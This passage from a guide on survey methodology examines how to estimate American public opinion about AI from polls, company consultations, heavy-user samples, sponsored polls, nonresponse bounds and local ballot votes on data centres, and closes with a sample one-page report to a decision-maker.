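In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel, including people who did not use AI. It called this the first time it had spoken to the general public, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the 2023 participants as a representative sample. Of those surveyed, 64% worried about job losses, while 22% of the interviewed Claude users had raised jobs or the economy. Most of that gap may come from the format, because survey respondents chose from a list and interviewees had to think of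 the subject themselves.

### OpenAI's exercise on model behaviour

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

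Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants did not review the Model Spec, so the 80% does not directly measure support for it. The ranking model had also been trained earlier on human preferences, which might partly explain the agreement.

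OpenAI says that its criteria for choosing participants, including the ability to read English, introduced selection bias, and that the sample was small relative to the world's population. It adopted some of the proposed changes to the Model Spec, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of exercise.

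### What a survey of users would have shown

An analyst needs a survey that covers both users and non-users, and reports answers by level of AI use, to measure the error from hearing only from users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers this way for 1,320 US adults from a probability panel, surveyed in June and July. In the previous month, 34% had used AI many times or almost every day (heavy users), 45% had used it less often (light users) and 21% had not used it.

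The second column of figures shows what a survey of users alone would have found. For example, 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, so the weighted average for all users is (45 × 40 + 34 × 29) ÷ 79 = 35%.

| Answer | Everyone | All users | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 18% | 20% | 29% | 9% |
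| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 39% | 35% | 29% | 54% |
| AI's effect on education will be positive | 29% | 32% | 44% | 14% |
| AI's effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 67% | 63% | 71% |

Leaving out non-users changes the result by their share of the population times the difference between users and non-users. For the share of people who see a negative effect on the country, the change is 0.21 × (35 − 54), or about −4 percentage points. The error is modest because most people now use AI at least occasionally.

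The error grows if heavy users are also more willing to answer. If they were three times as likely as light users to respond to a company's request, they would supply 69% of the replies, and the survey would show 24% positive and 32% negative. A survey that reached only heavy users would show opinion evenly divided, although negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than two to one among the whole public.

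The subgroups are small. The margin of error is about 8 points for non-users and 6 for heavy users, so the 25-point gap between them on negative effects is clear, but the 8-point gap on regulation is not.

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on employment over ten years, the groups gave almost identical answers. Anthropic asked which harms personally concerned people, and found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. A company therefore cannot assume that the error is the same for every question on a subject.

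A survey of current users also misses people who have given up on the product. Between the spring and summer Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who were heavy users fell from 38% to 34%. Heavy users' views went from 23% positive and 34% negative to 29% positive and 29% negative, while views among the whole public changed less, from 17% positive and 42% negative to 18% and 39%. The shift among heavy users could be chance in groups this small, but disappointed people leaving the group would produce the same pattern. Interviewing former users would help a company tell which explanation is right.

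### A second survey of heavy users

A Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults in May 2026 found much larger differences. The 18% who used AI several times a day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Asked whose judgement on regulating AI they trusted more, 44% of these users chose the head of an AI company and 34% their member of Congress, compared with 26% and 34% of all adults.

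The two surveys conflict on data centres. Two-thirds of Morning Consult's heavy users supported having one built locally, compared with 17% of Annenberg's. Morning Consult defined heavy use more strictly, but that cannot explain the gap. Annenberg's heavy users who supported a local data centre made up about 6% of all adults. Since 18% of adults use AI several times a day, support in that group would be only about a third even if all of those supporters belonged to it.

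Question wording probably explains part of the rest. Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 23% of its heavy users did. Morning Consult also asked about a package of benefits, such as lower electricity bills, and it is unclear from its summary whether the two-thirds had heard about it. Careless answers may also contribute, because someone who ticks the most enthusiastic option throughout an online survey will look like a heavy user who approves of everything. The poll supports the conclusion that heavy users are unusual, but its 20-to-40-point gaps may be too large.

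### Users want regulation too

AI users and the rest of the public largely agree that AI needs more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology. But frequent users were much more hopeful about AI. Among them, 40% were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 11% and 58% of people who used AI rarely or never.

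Anthropic found the same agreement among the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Of these daily users, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed. But they were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop, and they trusted AI companies more. A survey of customers might therefore correctly show that most people want regulation, but mislead the company about how fast the public wants AI to develop and whom the public trusts to make decisions about it.

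### What insiders assume about the public

Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts and more than 5,000 US adults. It found that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences. They are not a random sample of AI company staff, since many engineers and managers never present at a conference, but like the staff, they chose to work on AI.

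Pew's Eileen Yam discussed other gaps between experts and the public in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Nearly 80% of experts thought that people in the United States interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults said the same. Yam pointed out that people do not always know when they are using AI, so the experts may be partly right about how often people interact with it.

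The experts may turn out to be right about jobs, but false consensus is still a danger for a company. An employee who shared the experts' view and assumed that the public did too would overestimate public optimism about jobs by 50 points. Employees who make this mistake may also leave important subjects out of a survey. Wiblin, who described himself as an AI insider, shared the public's worries about AI weakening human abilities and relationships, but would not have put them at the top of his list.

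Companies can test their staff's guesses about the public the same way a legislator's office can. Staff who choose the prompts or moderate the proposals should take the test first, since their mistakes affect what participants can say.

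## Comparing the sources and reporting what they show

Polls, consultation responses, forum posts and a panel's conclusions will often disagree. Starting from the source whose errors are easiest to estimate, usually a probability poll, and using the others to challenge it works better than averaging them all. Averaging the 88% support for licences in the British copyright consultation with a poll of ordinary adults, for example, would carry the consultation's error into the result.

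Two sources that agree are strong evidence only if they would go wrong in different ways. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, weights its sample to the result of the 2024 presidential election (*July 2026 Methodology*, 2026), and so does the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). If people who answer polls are unusual in a way that the weights miss, both polls will be wrong in the same way. A conclusion is safer when it also appears in a source biased in the opposite direction. For example, heavy users of AI like the technology more than most people do, yet most of these users think the government has done too little to regulate it.

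### The main US polls of 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's finding on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also covers pace, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the threat to human survival. The table lists these with a question on regulation from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and shortens every question except Quinnipiac's.

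| Poll | Sample | Dates in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Probability panel | 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |
| Pew Research Center | Probability panel | 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or are you not sure? | 63% too quickly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Random telephone numbers | September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
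| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Probability panel | 17 February–20 March, then 16 June–19 July | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65%, then 68%, too little |

The rise from 65% to 68% could easily be chance, since the margin of error allows for a change of anywhere from −2 to +7 points. In an October Navigator Research poll, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

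### Conclusions that survive a change of wording

Every kind of sample shows a majority who think AI is moving too fast. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found 71% in early May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports 60% among registered voters, although that question was about the use of AI rather than its development.

Offering "not sure" seems to make little difference to this result. In Pew's poll, 16% chose it and 19% said the pace was about right. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% called the pace about right in AP-NORC's poll, where the three answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody unsure. Without a "not sure" option, some people with no firm view may have picked the middle answer. The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may also have changed. In Quinnipiac's March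 poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is different from saying it was developing too fast.

Overall attitudes to AI are harder to express as one number. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), from the research site Our World in Data, compares five probability polls. The table shows those five, with details from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. It also includes a CNN poll reported in News Radio 1410's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026).

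| Poll (2026) | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Nearly 40% | About half | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | 57% | Not offered | 42% |
| CNN, September | 75% | Not offered | 25% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all six polls, so that conclusion is safe, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The ratio is nearly six to one in Pew's poll and less than one and a half to one in the Ipsos poll. Much of the difference comes from the middle answer, which people who would otherwise have been positive seem more likely to choose than people who would otherwise have been negative. The questions also differed. Pew contrasted concern with excitement, and Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society. A person can think AI is good for society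 and still feel more concerned than excited.

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do. In the Ipsos poll a month later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction likely. These results are compatible. An official could say that most Americans have some concern about AI threatening human survival, but not that most expect it to happen.

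On some questions the negative lead shrinks or reverses. Ipsos found that 50% considered AI good for them personally and 49% considered it bad, whereas in Quinnipiac's September poll 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. Opinion about personal effects is therefore unsettled. On medical research, 57% in Annenberg's spring survey expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. The negative lead may be unusual internationally. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

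Poll results also depend on whether a question mentions a trade-off. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81% chose safety. Pew Research Center asked only how important it was for the US to lead the world in AI. Its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called this extremely or very important and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Politicians can therefore find a poll result to support either speeding up AI or slowing it down.

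### Polls with a sponsor

A campaign group can commission a good poll, so the same checks apply to its polls as to any others: who answered, what they were asked, which results the group published, and whether an outside poll got similar results.

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) comes from a group that argues for public oversight of advanced AI. It reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races want guardrails and 6% want no regulation. The respondents were likely voters from online panels in eight states, with a separate sample from ten House districts, so the release should not present them as "the American public". The result is still believable, because 91% of adults in Quinnipiac's telephone poll called guardrails important. But almost anyone can agree to "guardrails" when the alternative is no regulation, so the result does not help an official choose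 between two bills.

The wording is a bigger problem in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). The question was whether AI could soon be used dangerously, with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail given as examples, and 63% said yes. Respondents who had never thought of these dangers learned of them from the question, and answering no meant ruling out even the possibility of dangerous use.

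Claims about sampling also need checking. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says that all 2,000 respondents, who were recruited by text message and from a panel, were "randomly selected". If the panel was opt-in, its respondents were randomly selected only from people who had volunteered to join.

Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) is a collection of other organisations' polls, so the main risk is bias in which polls it includes. Five of its 24 entries come from the AI Policy Institute. The memo opens with the claim that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment, which goes further than its evidence. Most of the polls it lists show support for rules or a slower pace, and in one only 17% said "expert-level" AI should never be developed.

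One entry shows how much the choice of poll can matter. In November 2025, a YouGov poll with the Institute for Family Studies found that 57% opposed and 19% supported letting Congress block state AI laws through a military spending bill, a ratio of three to one. In YouGov's own poll the following April, described earlier, the question did not mention the military bill, and opponents led by only four to three. Some people in the November poll may have objected more to using a military bill than to blocking state AI laws.

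Industry polls can fail in the same way, as the technology trade association CCIA's British poll on copyright did by leaving out payment.

### How far the people who did not answer could change the result

Even without a sponsor, a poll depends on the few people who agree to answer. An analyst can calculate the furthest the true figure could be from the published one. Let *f* be the share of invited people who answered and *a* the share of them who agree:

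lowest possible share = *f* × *a*

highest possible share = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*)

If 5% of the people contacted answer and 64% of them agree, agreement among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 3% (0.05 × 0.64), if all the others disagree, to 98% (3% + 95%), if they all agree. These worst-case bounds don't account for chance or false answers, and for a modern poll they are too wide to be useful on their own.

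Following up a few of the people who did not answer narrows the bounds a great deal. In the example from the section on sampling, 500 of 10,000 people replied, half of them in favour of stricter rules. A follow-up of 500 of the others brought 200 replies, 80 of them in favour. If the 300 who did not reply to the follow-up were all against, support among the 9,500 who did not answer at first would be 80 ÷ 500 = 16%. If they were all in favour, it would be 380 ÷ 500 = 76%. The bounds for the whole population are then about 18% and 75%, instead of 2.5% and 97.5%.

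A break-even calculation is usually more informative. It finds how different the silent people would have to be for the majority to disappear:

break-even share = (0.5 − *f* × *a*)/(1 − *f*)

If 5% of people answer a poll and 64% of them agree, there is no overall majority only if agreement among those who did not answer is (0.5 − 0.032)/0.95 = 49% or less, about 15 points lower. This gap hardly changes with the response rate. AP-NORC's July poll had a rate of 7.4%, and 2025 surveys on the same panel had rates of 2.3% to 3.3%, according to the American Statistical Association (2026). The required gap is about 14 to 15 points at all of these rates.

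The larger a majority in a poll, the more respondents and nonrespondents would have to differ to erase it. At a 5% response rate, a gap of about 2 points between the two groups would erase the 52% majority in Pew's poll who are more concerned than excited about AI. It would take a gap of about 38 points to erase the 86% majority in Quinnipiac's poll who support independent safety standards even if they slow AI down.

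A 15-point gap on the pace of AI is possible but unlikely. It would be about two-thirds as large as the gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) on the question, and AP-NORC already weights by past vote. The known differences between respondents and nonrespondents produce much smaller errors. If a poll overstates turnout by 9 points, as good panels did in 2020, and voters and non-voters differ by 9 points on the question, the result moves by 0.09 × 9, or less than 1 point. If a poll reached only half of the 21% of adults who don't use AI, its estimate of the share expecting a negative effect on the country would be about 2 points too low.

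Yet errors of about the necessary size have occurred even after weighting, as in the Census Bureau's vaccination survey.

The majority could also disappear if the people who did not answer were more often unsure, even if they were no more likely to disagree. In Pew's February poll, 16% were unsure, and 75% of those with an opinion thought AI was advancing too quickly. If nonrespondents with an opinion were split the same way, but 34% of all nonrespondents were unsure, just under half of all nonrespondents would say "too quickly". People who ignore a survey may well have no opinion about AI, so this is a more believable way for the 64% figure to be wrong than a hidden group of enthusiasts.

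### Polls and votes on data centres

Votes provide a check that does not depend on survey responses. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

The polls had also found opposition to new data centres. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's March survey, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area in the spring and 61% in the summer, when only 14% were in favour. Few respondents were new, and opposition rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 who answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain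 the rise. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country.

The votes also count against the idea that people only pretended to object, because a ballot is secret. But they do not confirm the polls' percentages. If local opposition averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between places, opponents would win about 38 of 41 votes. If it averaged 75% with the same spread, they would win nearly all 41, so the number of wins barely distinguishes the two averages. The places that voted are also not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. A better test would compare the vote in each place with an MRP estimate made beforehand.

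### Voters and non-voters

An election has its own selection effect, because people choose whether to vote. The formula from the first section applies, with the chance of voting in place of the chance of answering.

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) covers 2,840 registered voters whom the company matched to voter files. Among those who had voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 50% of those who had not. Across the whole sample, 57% did, so a policymaker who heard only from general-election voters would overestimate demand by 2 points. Among people who had voted in a primary, 71% wanted significant regulation, 14 points more than in the whole sample.

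Verasight concludes that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians to regulate. This conclusion is reasonable for a legislator who fears a primary challenge, but the general-election difference is small. The "non-voters" were registered and willing to take surveys, so the study excludes people who never register.

Turnout can have the opposite effect on results about data centres. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centres, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters are probably slightly less opposed than the public. An analyst should therefore state whether a figure describes adults, registered voters or likely voters. The group should fit the decision, bearing in mind that a law on AI also affects people who don't vote.

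### Widely held and weakly felt

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of registered voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked it. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore made AI a priority, compared with 5% of everyone else. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but the belief seems to have had little effect on people's priorities.

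The title's "don't care" is too strong, because someone can worry about AI and still put rent and medical bills first. The results also depend on how many priorities people may choose. Navigator Research let people pick five issues, and 21% included AI in October 2026, up from 7% in December 2025. The share choosing inflation and the cost of living was 61%.

Weakly felt opinions can change quickly in either direction. Annenberg interviewed the same people twice and found their views moderately stable. Their answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centres. Real changes of mind and careless answers would both lower these figures.

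Low salience also explains why an official may hear little from a majority. If 64% of a district thinks AI is moving too fast but few of them rank it highly among their concerns, most will never write, and the letters will come from the minority on either side who consider AI a priority.

### A model report to a decision-maker

The following report answers one question and would fit on a page.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Our best estimate is 64% of adults, from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people on 24–28 September 2026. About a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. The published margin of error is 2.9 points, but it covers only chance. More than nine in ten people selected for polls like this one never take part, and allowing for them, we would put the true figure between 55% and 73%. This range assumes an error no larger than the 9 points by which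 similar panels overstated turnout in 2020, which we cannot prove. People who don't use AI are probably more common among those who don't take part, and on a related question non-users were more negative than users, even with their "not sure" answers counted. The true figure is therefore more likely to be slightly above 64% than below it, though it could be lower if many of the missing people have no opinion. Polls with other designs gave similar results, with 63% in a Pew Research Center poll in February that offered "not sure" and 71% on YouGov's opt-in panel in May. The AP-NORC poll does not show support for any particular law. AI is also a lower priority than the cost of living, since 21% put it among their top five issues in October, compared with 61% for prices. We have not counted the letters and emails this office received, because the people who sent them chose to write.
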